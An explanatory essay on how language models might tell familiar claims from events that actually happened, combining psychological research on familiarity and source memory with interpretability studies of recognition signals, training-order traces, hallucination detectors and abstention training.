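# How language models could tell what is familiar from what actually happened

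## Familiarity, source and occurrence, and what a transformer stores

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Training on a very large body of writing enables it to answer questions about many real people, places and events, but it can also answer in the same assured tone about things that never existed. Researchers call such an output a hallucination, meaning a confident statement that is false or has no support in the model's sources. Many hallucinations involve a name, claim or event that resembles the training text closely enough to be mistaken for something known, although the event never took place or nobody recorded it.

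Unicode, the international standard that assigns a code to every character on a phone or computer, has emoji for a dolphin, an octopus and several fish, but not for a seahorse. Yet when asked for the seahorse emoji, OpenAI's GPT-5 responded as if it existed and had great trouble reaching an answer, according to heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*. Anthropic's Claude did little better.

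Many people make the same mistake about the seahorse emoji, and Sephton (2026) notes in *Long time no sea* that they can describe it in detail, as small, with a curled tail, and usually facing left. Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* classes this as a Mandela effect, a shared false memory named after people's mistaken recollection that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s (he died in 2013). Unicode has not added a seahorse since. Digitec's *Cucumber, Comet & Co* covers the nine draft emojis for version 18.0, which include a lighthouse and a fishing net but no seahorse. Broni (2026), in *What's New In Unicode 18.0*, reported the approval of the new list on 16 September 2026.

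Theia Vogel, an independent researcher quoted in the blog post *llms and the seahorse emoji*, guesses that models may say a seahorse emoji exists because so many people in the training data believe it does. Her other guess is that people and models may arrive at the belief separately, since Unicode has so many other sea creatures that a seahorse is reasonable to expect. (Somebody formally proposed one, but the proposal failed in 2018.) Under the first guess, models learned a false claim from the training text, whereas under the second they could make the error even if no text had contained the claim. We can't tell from this case which guess is right, because many people do hold the belief and Unicode does have many other sea creatures.

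Sephton found a seahorse among the pictorial characters in the manual of a 1988 Toshiba word processor, the Rupo JW 95F, though Emojipedia thinks it almost certainly isn't the one people picture. So it is accurate to say only that Unicode has never had a seahorse. People who insisted before this discovery that a seahorse emoji had once existed were right in a sense, even though they didn't remember one.

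### Familiarity and recollection

Psychologists studied this sort of error in people long before language models existed, and their vocabulary also applies to models. Familiarity is a signal that something resembles what one has met before, with no details of when, where or from whom. Recollection is the retrieval of a particular past episode with its context. In the standard example, a passenger on a bus is sure she has seen a man's face before, which is familiarity. If she then remembers him serving behind the counter at the butcher's shop, that is recollection.

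In laboratory experiments, people study a list of words and then judge test words as old or new. For each "old" answer, they may also report whether they remember seeing the word on the list or merely know that it was there. In a more objective test, they identify the source, such as the colour of the word or the voice that read it. Huang and Shanks (2021), in *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*, review a long dispute about what produces these answers.

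Dual-process theories hold that familiarity and recollection are separate processes. Familiarity is fast and comes in degrees, while recollection, in most versions, either succeeds or fails. In support, one group of experimenters found that people could usually name the source of words they "remembered" but not of words they merely "knew". Some amnesic patients recognise items as well as anyone but do badly at identifying the source. Flashing a word too briefly to notice just before it appears as a test item raises "know" answers more than "remember" answers.

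Single-process theories posit one scale of memory strength with two cut-offs, a lower one for "know" and a higher one for "remember". The best evidence for them is that "know" answers come with correct source judgments more often than chance, which should not happen if knowing contained no trace of the episode. Huang and Shanks add further evidence. In their first experiment, 48 students studied words in two font sizes and two screen positions. At test, each word emerged slowly from behind a mask, and the students pressed a key as soon as they could read it. Across the experiments, people identified words faster on the trials where they also got the source right. This fits the idea that ease of processing, usually taken as a basis of familiarity, is related to source memory. It does not show that the ease produced the correct answers, since a word studied attentively might be both quicker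 to read and remembered in more detail.

The psychologists John Wixted and Laura Mickes proposed a compromise that keeps two signals, makes both continuous, and bases confidence on their sum. This accounts for the bus passenger who is certain she knows a face but has no idea from where. The dispute about the human brain remains open, but the definitions are useful for language models under any of these theories, because a strength value alone, however high, does not identify the butcher's shop as the place she knows the face from.

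### How people work out where a memory came from

Source monitoring means working out where remembered information came from. Its best-studied part is reality monitoring, which separates what a person produced (a thought, a dream, a plan) from what came from outside. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye introduced the term "reality monitoring" in 1981, and it became part of the wider source monitoring framework in the early 1990s. The terminology database Loterre still uses the 1993 wording, which contrasts "internally generated" with "externally derived" information.

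The framework's central claim is that memories carry no label identifying their source. In the encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, Johnson and Mitchell say that people infer the source from the features that come to mind. Memories of perceived events tend to include more colour, sound, place and time than memories of imagined events, which tend to include more traces of the mental effort of imagining. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers a news story with sounds but no pictures, and so concludes that it came from the radio. Most such judgments are quick, but slower reasoning can overrule them. For example, someone might vividly remember Frank talking to Paul at a party, but reject the memory because they know Frank was out of town that week.

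The inference sometimes fails because the feature profiles of different sources overlap. People who hear "thread", "haystack" and "sharp" often falsely remember hearing "needle", presumably because the list made them think of it. People who hear that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher often remember hearing that he broke it. Johnson and Mitchell stress that accurate and inaccurate attributions arise from the same mechanisms, so there is no separate faulty process to remove.

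Other memories can also cause misjudgments. In three studies reported in *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, Henkel and Franklin had people perceive some objects and imagine others. People were more likely to claim they had perceived an imagined object when it looked like, or was related in meaning to, something they had perceived. The error rate rose with the number of perceived objects that the imagined one resembled.

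On this account, people do as well as they do because the features of an event become bound together as it happens. Brain imaging and studies of amnesia indicate that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, is central to that binding, and some proposed memory designs for language models imitate it. Researchers have also begun to give language models reality-monitoring tests.

### Three questions inside the word "happened"

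Suppose a user pastes a letter into a chat, and the letter claims that a small company went bankrupt in March. An hour later the user asks the model whether that happened. The model might have to answer any of the following questions.

*Was this in the training text?* This question is about exposure, which means that a text was in the training data, whether or not what it says is true. The answer is almost certainly no for the letter and probably yes for the seahorse emoji, because so many people have written that they remember the emoji.

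*Was it said in this conversation, and by whom?* The writer of the letter mentioned the bankruptcy. The user pasted the claim but has not endorsed it. Answering this question is source monitoring in the strict sense, and it becomes reality monitoring when the possible sources include the model's own earlier replies.

*Did it take place in the world?* This is occurrence in the ordinary sense. The other two answers don't settle it, since the company may still be solvent.

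Research on human memory has given less attention than one might expect to whether a remembered event actually occurred. A reader can remember exactly which novel a duke died in, and so be right about the source, even though the duke never existed. *Memory of Fictional Information* argues that earlier theories fall short because some do not address fictionality, some address it without relating it to memory, and others do not distinguish fact from fiction within memory. This gap matters more for a language model than for a person, because people can also rely on perception and the model's training data is full of novels, jokes, rumours and hypothetical cases.

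Familiarity is related to occurrence, since people write a good deal about things that took place, but the two come apart in both directions.

| | Occurred | Did not occur |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | The first Moon landing in 1969 | Nelson Mandela's death in prison in the 1980s |
| **Unfamiliar** | A private telephone call that nobody wrote down | A vote by Paraguay's lighthouse keepers to rename the colour green |

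A system that answered "yes" to whatever was familiar and "no" to everything else would get the Moon landing and the lighthouse keepers right, but it would also affirm Mandela's death in prison and deny the telephone call. It would score very well on a test made up of famous events and absurd inventions, which is one reason to check what a test contains before trusting a high score. For anyone without a record of the telephone call, the right response is to abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that one does not know.

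### Familiarity as a sum of similarities

Global matching models are one family of theories about how a familiarity signal could arise. In these models, as Osth, Fox and colleagues (2018) explain in *The list strength effect in source memory*, memory compares the test item with every stored item at once, adds up the similarities, and classifies the item as old if the total exceeds a cut-off. This process can mistake a new item for an old one. Suppose a memory holds four items. A lure, which was never stored, has a similarity of 0.6 to each of them, for a total of 2.4. One of the stored items has a similarity of 1.0 to itself and 0.1 to each of the other three, for a total of 1.3. Any cut-off low enough to accept this stored item would also accept the lure.

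| Test item | Similarities | Sum | Best single match | Sum of cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lure | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.864 |
| Stored item | 1.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.003 |

The summed similarity is higher for the lure (2.4) than for the stored item (1.3), so no cut-off can accept the stored item and reject the lure. The best single match is higher for the stored item. The last column shows that a sum can also favour the stored item if the memory cubes each similarity before adding, because cubing shrinks weak resemblances much more than strong ones. The result therefore depends on how sharply the comparison favours one close match over several loose ones.

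The example is deliberately a hard case for summing. Osth and colleagues point out that summing works well with lists of unrelated words, because an item's match to its own trace outweighs everything else. It fails for items such as "needle" that sit in the middle of a cluster, and the rising error rate in Henkel and Franklin's studies is what one would expect from a summed signal.

Osth and colleagues extend the same calculation to source. If a person studied "truck" in red and other words in green, she can probe her memory with "truck in red" and then with "truck in green", and compare the two totals. Each stored item adds to the total its similarity to the word multiplied by its similarity to the colour. If two of the four items above are red and two are green, and a colour match counts 1 and a mismatch 0, the stored item, if red, scores 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.1 for red and 0.2 for green. The lure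 scores 1.2 for each colour, so the comparison gives it no source, even though it is more familiar than the stored item.

This works only because the four items were not all the same colour. Had all four been red, the lure would have scored 2.4 for red and zero for green, and the memory would have assigned it a source with high confidence. The procedure also requires the colour to have been bound to the word at study, since no comparison at test can recover a colour that was never stored.

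The experiments behind the model used lists of 32 words, half in each of two colours and positions. Some lists showed every word once, and others showed half the words four times. Some dual-process models predict that the repetitions should damage source memory for the words shown once, but not old/new recognition. The first experiment found this pattern, but the other two, which counted only words that people had recognised, did not. The researchers attribute the original effect to guessing about unrecognised words. These results give some support to treating source as a more specific kind of matching, though only for word lists.

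Results on language models often use d′ ("d-prime") to measure how well a signal separates two classes, such as real and invented events. It is the distance between the signal's averages for the two classes, divided by the standard deviation that the classes share. A d′ of 0 means that the averages are equal. With a d′ of 1, a cut-off midway between the averages classifies about 69 per cent of cases correctly if the signal follows a bell curve in each class and the classes are equally common.

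The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random member of the first class scores higher than a random member of the second. The curve plots correct acceptances against false alarms as the cut-off moves. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Under the same bell curves, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.76.

Neither number changes when the cut-off moves. A model that only learns to answer "I don't know" more often will invent fewer events but also deny more real ones, and its d′ will stay the same.

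### What training leaves behind

Most current large language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Every layer contains an operation called attention, which computes a query for each position in the text and scores how well every earlier token matches it. Attention then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 and mixes in information from the earlier tokens in proportion to their shares. The conversion uses an exponential, which favours close matches much as cubing did above, so a transformer is not limited to plain sums. The context window is the text that attention can use while the model produces an answer. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next.

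All these calculations depend on the weights, the numbers fixed by training, in which the model's general knowledge resides. During training the program takes a passage, predicts each token from the ones before it, and computes a loss of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. Suppose the passage reads "The first Moon landing took place in 1969", and the model gives "1969" a probability of 0.20, counting the year as one token. The loss is 1.61. The training procedure then works out, for each weight *w*, the slope *g* of the loss with respect to that weight, and moves the weight a little way downhill:

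*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η*g*

Here η is a small positive number that sets the step size. If the step raises the probability of "1969" to 0.25, the loss on that token falls to 1.39.

The step has made the content more predictable. It has not added an entry saying that the model met this sentence, on this date, in this encyclopedia. After *T* such steps each weight equals

*w*(0) − η(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₜ)

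with the final subscript standing for step *T*, and only the total survives. It is like a bank balance without a statement: every payment has affected the figure, and the figure does not list the payments. The optimisers that laboratories use in practice are more elaborate and keep running averages of past slopes, but those are totals too, and answering a question does not draw on them.

This arithmetic does not depend on whether the passage is true. A forum post falsely recalling a seahorse emoji produces a loss, a slope and a step in the same way as a passage about the Moon landing. The loss compares a prediction with the next token, and has no term for the writer's reliability or for whether the writer was telling a story.

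The weights do hold traces of some individual texts, and models can recite some passages word for word, especially those that occur many times in the training data. Models can also learn dates, authors and places of publication that a text mentions, but they learn these as part of the content, by predicting tokens like any others. The weights hold provenance, a record of where, when and from whom information came, only to the extent that someone wrote it into the passage and the model learned to connect the two. In psychological terms, the weights resemble semantic memory, which is general knowledge detached from the occasions on which it was learned, much more than episodic memory, which ties each event to its own time, place and circumstances.

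The context window, by contrast, holds the words of the current conversation as separate tokens in their original order, usually with markers that show where one speaker stops and another begins. Attention can therefore look up whether the user mentioned a bankruptcy, as long as the passage still fits in the window. Once the passage drops out, an ordinary model has no trace of it, because conversation does not change the weights.

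Exposure is harder to establish from inside the model. The most direct counterpart of familiarity there is the probability the model assigns to a sentence. This can be high because the training data contained that exact sentence many times or because it contained thousands of similar ones, and the probability alone is not enough to tell which.

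## The view that transformers already carry the signal and need only be trained to use it

Before a transformer produces the probability of a sentence, it computes thousands of other numbers for every token, called activations. Several teams have searched these for a better sign than probability of what the model has encountered before. Their findings support the least disruptive of the proposed remedies, which is to train the model further without redesigning it. If a model already computes whether it recognises a name, further training could make its answers depend on that recognition more reliably.

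There is good evidence that such signals exist and that training can connect them to a model's answers. Researchers mostly disagree about whether the signals indicate that something happened or only that the model has encountered a description of it.

### What one exposure leaves behind

*Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (Orhan, 2023) reports an early experiment whose design came from the psychology of memory. Orhan trained 19 models, with between 125 million and 13 billion weights, on 600 sentences from blog posts too recent to be in the models' original training data. Each sentence appeared one, two or three times. Orhan then paired every studied sentence with a new one and compared the model's loss on the two. Lower loss stood in for familiarity, so a trial counted as correct if the studied sentence had the lower loss.

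After a single exposure, almost all the models scored very high, above the human estimate from a similar experiment that Roger Shepard published in 1967. Accuracy stayed high even when the new sentence differed from the studied one by a single synonym, such as "duty" for "obligation". Recall was harder for the models, which could not reliably complete a sentence from its first half after one exposure, though most could after three.

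Orhan also kept training one of the models, GPT-J-6B, on news sentences to see how long the memories lasted. Recall of the original sentences dropped steeply over the first ten updates and more slowly after that. Even after 100,000 updates, the model could still complete some of them almost perfectly. Recognition declined much less than recall. A model can therefore favour a sentence it has seen long after losing the ability to reproduce it, which is close to what psychologists mean by familiarity without recollection.

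These models are now old, but the training step works the same way today. The larger limitation is that every recognition trial supplied a second sentence for comparison. When two sentences differ by one synonym, they share nearly everything that makes a sentence easy or hard to predict, so a small drop in loss is enough to identify the studied one. A user who asks about one event supplies no second sentence to compare. Orhan did find that after one exposure, strings of random words could have a lower loss than ordinary sentences, but the same training had made ordinary sentences less probable, so memory of the strings only partly explains the reversal. He also tuned the learning rate and batch size to get the best memory he could. The experiments therefore show how much a model can remember from a single exposure, and it may remember less after ordinary training.

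### Directions for known and unknown names

Loss is a crude measure because it combines everything that makes a text predictable. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for something more specific inside Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. At every layer, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which later layers read and add to. We can picture the list as a point in a space with many dimensions, and a pattern in it as a direction. Each list contains many patterns at once, which makes them hard to separate.

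A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that pulls them apart. It takes the list *x* and computes a much longer list of strengths, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds *x* from the few that remain:

*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Each *d* is a fixed direction the autoencoder has learned, and *b* is a constant. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty for every nonzero strength. The penalty pushes the autoencoder to use few directions to describe each list, and the directions it learns often correspond to something a person can name.

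To find directions for recognition, Ferrando and colleagues took the names of almost 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked the model for facts about each, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They then recorded which directions were active at the last token of each name. A direction's score for detecting unknown names was the share of unknown names on which it was active minus the share of known ones. A direction active on 90 per cent of unknown names and 5 per cent of known ones, for example, would score 0.85.

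A direction might score well only because it detects obscure basketball players, so the researchers scored each one separately on players, films, cities and songs and kept the one whose lowest score was highest. They also discarded directions that were active on more than 2 per cent of random tokens. The best directions, one for known names and one for unknown names, were in the middle layers. The "known" direction is active on LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". The "unknown" direction is active on a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, "20 Angry Men", "Turquoise Submarine" and even the misspelling "Michael Joordan". These are selected examples, but they are encouraging because a memory that adds up loose resemblances would treat a near miss like "Turquoise Submarine" as familiar.

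The next step was steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the model works:

*x*(new) = *x* + α*d*

Ferrando and colleagues tested the chat version of the smaller Gemma model on 100 questions about unknown names. Pushing its activations along the "unknown" direction made it decline almost every question, while pushing them along the "known" direction slightly reduced how often it declined. When they altered the weights so that no layer could write in the "unknown" direction, the model declined far fewer questions.

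The directions came from autoencoders that Google had trained on the base model, before the training that turned it into a chat assistant. This is the most important point for the view, because it suggests that chat training taught the model to decline by using a distinction it already drew.

The steering was strong, at about twice the usual length of the residual stream, and its effects were inconsistent. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin, although it had failed the test of knowing anything about him. With α at 400, its output was that it could find no information, but at 500 the output described him as a professional soccer player. The experiment that removed the direction is better evidence of the direction's role in ordinary use, because it added nothing artificial to the activations. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model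 and in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

The directions also affect how the model retrieves facts. Each layer runs several attention calculations side by side, called heads. In Gemma, early heads gather the parts of a name into its last token, and later heads carry facts from there to the position where the answer begins. Ferrando and colleagues found that these later heads attended more to known names. Steering along the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even to well-known names, and steering along the "known" direction increased it. Steering presumably changes how well the name's last token matches those heads' queries. Weak recognition thus makes the model more likely to decline to answer and also reduces the facts that reach the answer.

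Gemma made much less use of the signal when asked directly whether it knew a name. When asked "Are you sure you know" this film or player, it leaned towards yes even for unknown names, and steering changed the answer only slightly. Someone who favours more training would see this as something training could improve, because the model contains the information but its yes-or-no answer barely reflects it.

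But the researchers sorted the names by whether the model could state facts about them. Even the unknown players and songs were real, since Wikidata listed them. The directions therefore separate what the model can describe from what it can't, and an obscure town and an imaginary one could easily look the same.

### Declining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a related result in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they used a method they call circuit tracing, which follows how groups of activations influence one another between question and answer. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, they found that Claude declined unfamiliar questions by default, and that "known entity" circuits could override this, sometimes wrongly.

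Suppose a user asks for the title of an engineer's first report. The engineer's name is common in the training text, but none of her reports appeared there. The name activates the recognition feature, which switches off the model's default of declining to answer. The model then produces the most probable continuation, a title that sounds like other engineering titles. If the name had been completely unfamiliar, the default would have stayed on and the model would have declined to answer. The risk of a made-up answer is therefore greatest for people and events that the training text covers only in part.

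Ferrando and colleagues produced this kind of misfire on purpose in Gemma. Without steering, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, an imaginary person. When they steered it along the "known" direction, it invented an answer. In both models, the decision to answer depends on recognising the name, even though answering requires knowing a particular fact about the person.

It is unclear how many hallucinations arise this way. *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, an unofficial summary of the Claude research, attributes hallucinations to the recognition feature activating when it shouldn't, but also notes that the tracing method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts.

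### A trace of training order

A recognition signal shows at most that the model has seen a name before. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) asked whether activations also reveal when the model saw it. They trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, further on six datasets in sequence, with five passes through each. The datasets contained four question-and-answer pairs about each of 16,000 famous people. The researchers gave each person a meaningless alias so that the model couldn't use what it had learned about them earlier. For example, one question was when *sjdhf* was born, and the answer was "1st century BC".

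They then asked the model questions that were not in this training, such as what an alias meant, and averaged its activations over the names from each of the six stages. The six averages lay almost on a straight line in a suitably chosen plane, in the exact order of training. Four separate runs with different aliases and test questions produced roughly parallel lines. There would be no reason for the lines to be parallel if each run had created its own direction, so the researchers suspect that the direction already existed in the starting model.

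Although the averages lined up neatly, the individual cases overlapped a good deal, so the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell the names of one stage from those of another. Each probe was trained on 80 per cent of the names and tested on the other 20 per cent, so it couldn't succeed by memorising names. The researchers then trained the model for 30 more passes on all six datasets shuffled together, which removed any reason to keep the stages apart. In a separate experiment with only two stages, they tuned the model itself to say which stage an alias came from. Guessing would score 50 per cent in every row below.

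| Task | Accuracy after training in stages | Accuracy after mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe: first-stage or last-stage name, aliases like *sjdhf* | over 90% | about 63% |
| Probe: first-stage or last-stage name, aliases like *prickly cyan mouse* | about 80% | about 60% |
| Probe: which of two stages contained a particular question about a name | about 60% | no better than guessing |
| The tuned model's own answer: which of two stages a name came from | 79.8% | not reported |

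If the signal follows a bell curve in each group, the decline from 90 to 63 per cent corresponds to a fall in d′ from about 2.6 to 0.7. The remaining signal is too weak to rely on for any one name, but it is odd that any remains. The researchers suggest that training does not push a model to erase a harmless distinction.

When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model again on one of the earlier datasets as a seventh stage, that dataset's average moved to the most recent end of the line, so the direction does not track when the model first saw the data. Training on one stage for 15 passes instead of five also moved its average toward the recent end, so the amount of training matters too. Recency is not the whole explanation, because after the mixed training the model had seen all the names equally recently and their averages still kept the old order. The researchers leave open exactly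 what the direction measures.

The researchers ruled out some simple explanations, such as that the probes were only detecting larger activations or more confident predictions for names from a later stage. They rebalanced the data so that the two groups matched on six statistics of the activations, and separately on seven statistics of the model's output. At most token positions, the probes did about as well as probes trained on an equally small random sample. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5 models and, at about 85 per cent accuracy, in Llama-3.1-8B with a lighter method of tuning.

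A direction that Krasheninnikov and colleagues computed only by comparing names seen in training with names never seen also put the six stages in order. The recognition of known names found in the Gemma work might therefore be a coarse version of a finer scale of recency, or both might reflect some kind of confidence. The scale can also mislead. After training passed the fourth stage, the direction they first used for recency no longer separated names from the first stage from names the model had never seen, and they needed a different direction to do so.

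This evidence qualifies the comparison of the weights to a bank balance without a statement. The weights contain some hint of which group of training examples came last, but very little about any single example. A probe could barely identify which half of the training contained a given question, which falls far short of recollection.

The researchers also did not vary whether statements were true. The model acquired a trace of the name *sjdhf* even though nobody outside the laboratory has that name. A probe that perfectly identifies the training stage could therefore still be no help in deciding whether to believe what the model learned then. The models had at most 8 billion weights, and the researchers imposed the order of the stages through additional training. We don't know whether anyone could recover dates from the original training of a large commercial model.

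We also don't know whether models can use this trace without special tuning. Some evidence suggests that they can detect other internal events. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers inserted the pattern for a known concept into a model's activations. Models could sometimes detect the insertion and name the concept.

### Recall and truth

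In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (October 2025) challenge the idea that these signals could separate true answers from false ones. They argue that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject of a question. For example, Barack Obama's name often occurs near "Chicago" in the training text. That association helps a model complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly, but it can also lead the model to say he was born there, when he was born in Honolulu. Because the model draws on the same association for both answers, its activations may differ little between them.

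To test this, Cheang and colleagues gave 12,293 factual prompts to LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They then blocked attention from the end of the prompt to the subject's name and measured how much the predictions changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. For example, a model that knows nothing about a Brenda Johnston may say she was born in Portland, a guess that depends little on her name. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

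They then trained several detectors to separate correct answers from each kind of error. The figures below are AUCs for LLaMA, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the detector reads | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
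| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The subject's popularity, measured by monthly views of its Wikipedia page, detected unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did. This fits the idea that all these detectors pick up how much the model has learned about the subject. Popularity and probability were useless for detecting associated errors.

Attention to the subject's name fails to separate associated errors from correct answers partly because the researchers defined associated errors as wrong answers that depend on the name as strongly as correct ones do. They acknowledge this, but point out that other measures agree. For instance, the activations at the subject's name have about the same average length for correct answers and associated errors, but are up to 5 per cent shorter for unassociated errors. One could also object that associated errors made up only 16 per cent of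 LLaMA's mistakes, so a signal that catches the rest would still be very useful.

How useful a detector of unassociated errors would be depends on what people ask about, and most questions to chatbots probably concern fairly well-known things. Among the least popular subjects, 94 per cent of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors. Among the most popular, 52 per cent were correct, 14 per cent were associated errors and 34 per cent were unassociated errors. A perfect detector would leave 66 of every 100 answers on popular subjects, of which 14, or about one in five, would still be false.

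### Does a famous name mislead?

It would be natural to conclude that models go wrong by preferring whichever name they have met most often. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with pairs of scientists who had similar careers. Each question described someone in terms that suited both, then added a fact that ruled one of them out, and the model had to name the other. There were 2,925 questions and eight combinations of model and reasoning effort. Error rates ran from 2.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with little reasoning to 37.2 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2 without it. (Gemini had helped to write the questions, so its lead may not mean much.)

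The researchers measured fame by the views, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.3 per cent of the questions. In all eight combinations, the models made fewer errors on these questions than on the rest, the opposite of what we would expect if fame misled them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little reasoning, for example, got 17.4 per cent of these questions wrong, compared with 34.2 per cent of the rest. A likely reason is that models store more facts about famous scientists, including the facts that rule them out.

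Fame may still influence which mistake a model makes. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports tests of 22 models on multiple-choice questions. When the wrong options were the three most popular candidates, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy rose from 29.3 to 33.6 per cent, because some famous options were irrelevant and easy to eliminate. But when models erred, they tended to choose the popular options. This does not contradict the overall error rates in the scientist test, although the errors in that test showed no such tendency, possibly because Hu and colleagues had matched the two candidates so closely.

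They suggest that the errors come from a specific association, such as the one between a scientist and a prize, which can outweigh the fact that settles the question. This only partly supports the view that models need only be trained to use a signal they already carry. A signal that a name is known cannot help when the model knows both names, but the models often had the facts they needed. With little reasoning, Claude answered two direct questions about the deciding fact correctly in 76 per cent of cases, and still chose the wrong scientist in 19 per cent of those. More reasoning reduced its overall error rate from 23.9 to 6.2 per cent with no change to the architecture, though it did little for GPT-5.2 and made Gemini slightly worse.

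### Training a model to abstain

The most direct way to use a recognition signal is to train the model to decline whenever the signal is weak. Developers already do some of this. Google's report on Gemma 2, as Ferrando and colleagues note, says that examples of declining in the training data improved the model's factual accuracy. (Common benchmarks pull the other way, according to Adam Kalai and colleagues, because they reward a lucky guess more than an honest "I don't know".)

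Cheang and colleagues measured the effect of such training. They tuned LLaMA on 1,000 questions where it had made unassociated errors, now paired with a refusal, and on 1,000 it had answered correctly, with the answers unchanged. They then tested it on 200 new questions of each kind. It declined 82 per cent of the questions that had led to unassociated errors, a large gain, but it also declined 29.5 per cent of those it had previously answered correctly.

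The model declined to answer 28 per cent of the questions that had led to associated errors, no more often than it declined questions it could answer. For these errors, the training therefore taught the model to say "I don't know" more often, but not when to say it. Tuning directly on associated errors raised the figure only to 33 per cent.

We can work out roughly what this means for popular subjects if we assume that the same rates apply to them.

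| Per 100 questions on popular subjects | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 52 | 37 |
| Associated errors | 14 | 10 |
| Unassociated errors | 34 | 6 |
| Declined | 0 | 47 |

The share of answers that are correct rises from 52 to about 69 per cent, but 15 correct answers are lost. Users would see fewer false answers, though most of the remaining errors are associated ones, which are harder to detect from inside the model. The test used a single model of modest size and a small tuning set, and a developer with more data might do better on the other errors. It is less clear that more data would help with associated errors, because the probes detected little signal there.

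A model may say "I don't know" because the question is ambiguous or because it lacks the knowledge to answer. Ren, Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, object that studies often treat both kinds of refusal alike. The distinction matters in practice because a model should ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question but search for knowledge it lacks.

### Probes as a check on answers

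A developer can run a probe alongside the model, without retraining it, and hold back any answer that the probe flags. The developer can also choose the cut-off for flagging. Ferrando and colleagues found one direction in an earlier Gemma chat model that separated correct from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.73. That direction was also active on news text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

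If the best probe's scores for correct and wrong answers in the Singapore experiments follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 80 per cent of unassociated errors (AUC 0.93) would also flag about 11 per cent of correct answers. Catching 80 per cent of associated errors (AUC 0.69) would mean flagging about 56 per cent of correct answers. Few users would accept a system that withheld that many.

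The scientist questions were harder still. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three detectors that read activations scored between 0.57 and 0.66, and three that measured the model's uncertainty scored between 0.53 and 0.58. Hu and colleagues then gave a checking program the full profiles of both scientists, and it scored 0.99. They note that the comparison is uneven because the checker had information that the other detectors lacked. Still, the errors were easy to find with the profiles available.

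A probe's result may also depend on how the prompt is worded. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, in *Do We Know What LLMs Don’t Know?*, found that small changes to a prompt that preserved its meaning considerably altered which gaps in a model's knowledge the tests detected. They tested methods based on prompting and on the model's confidence, so their result applies to probes of activations only by analogy.

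### A separate gate at the output

Many companies use models whose activations they cannot see. For them the check has to work from the text alone. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, proposes a gate that scores the support for an answer and replaces it with an abstention when the support is too low. The gate computes three numbers between 0 and 1. *A* is the agreement among three separate answers to the same question, *P* is how similar the answer stays when the question is rephrased, and *C* is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the documents supplied with the question. The lack of support is then

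*S* = 1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*)/3

and the gate blocks the answer if *S* is above 0.55. Hintsanen compared this gate with a plain instruction to abstain when evidence was insufficient, and with the two together, on 50 questions. Ten were answerable from the documents. The other 40 called for abstention, because the documents lacked the answer or contradicted one another, or because the prompt demanded a confident reply without evidence. Accuracy in the table counts correct answers and correct abstentions. The false-answer columns give the share of questions on which the model answered wrongly or should have abstained.

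| | GPT-4o: accuracy | GPT-4o: false answers | GPT-3.5-turbo: accuracy | GPT-3.5-turbo: false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Instruction | 98% | 0% | 94% | 6% |
| Gate | 82% | 18% | 76% | 24% |
| Both | 98% | 0% | 96% | 4% |

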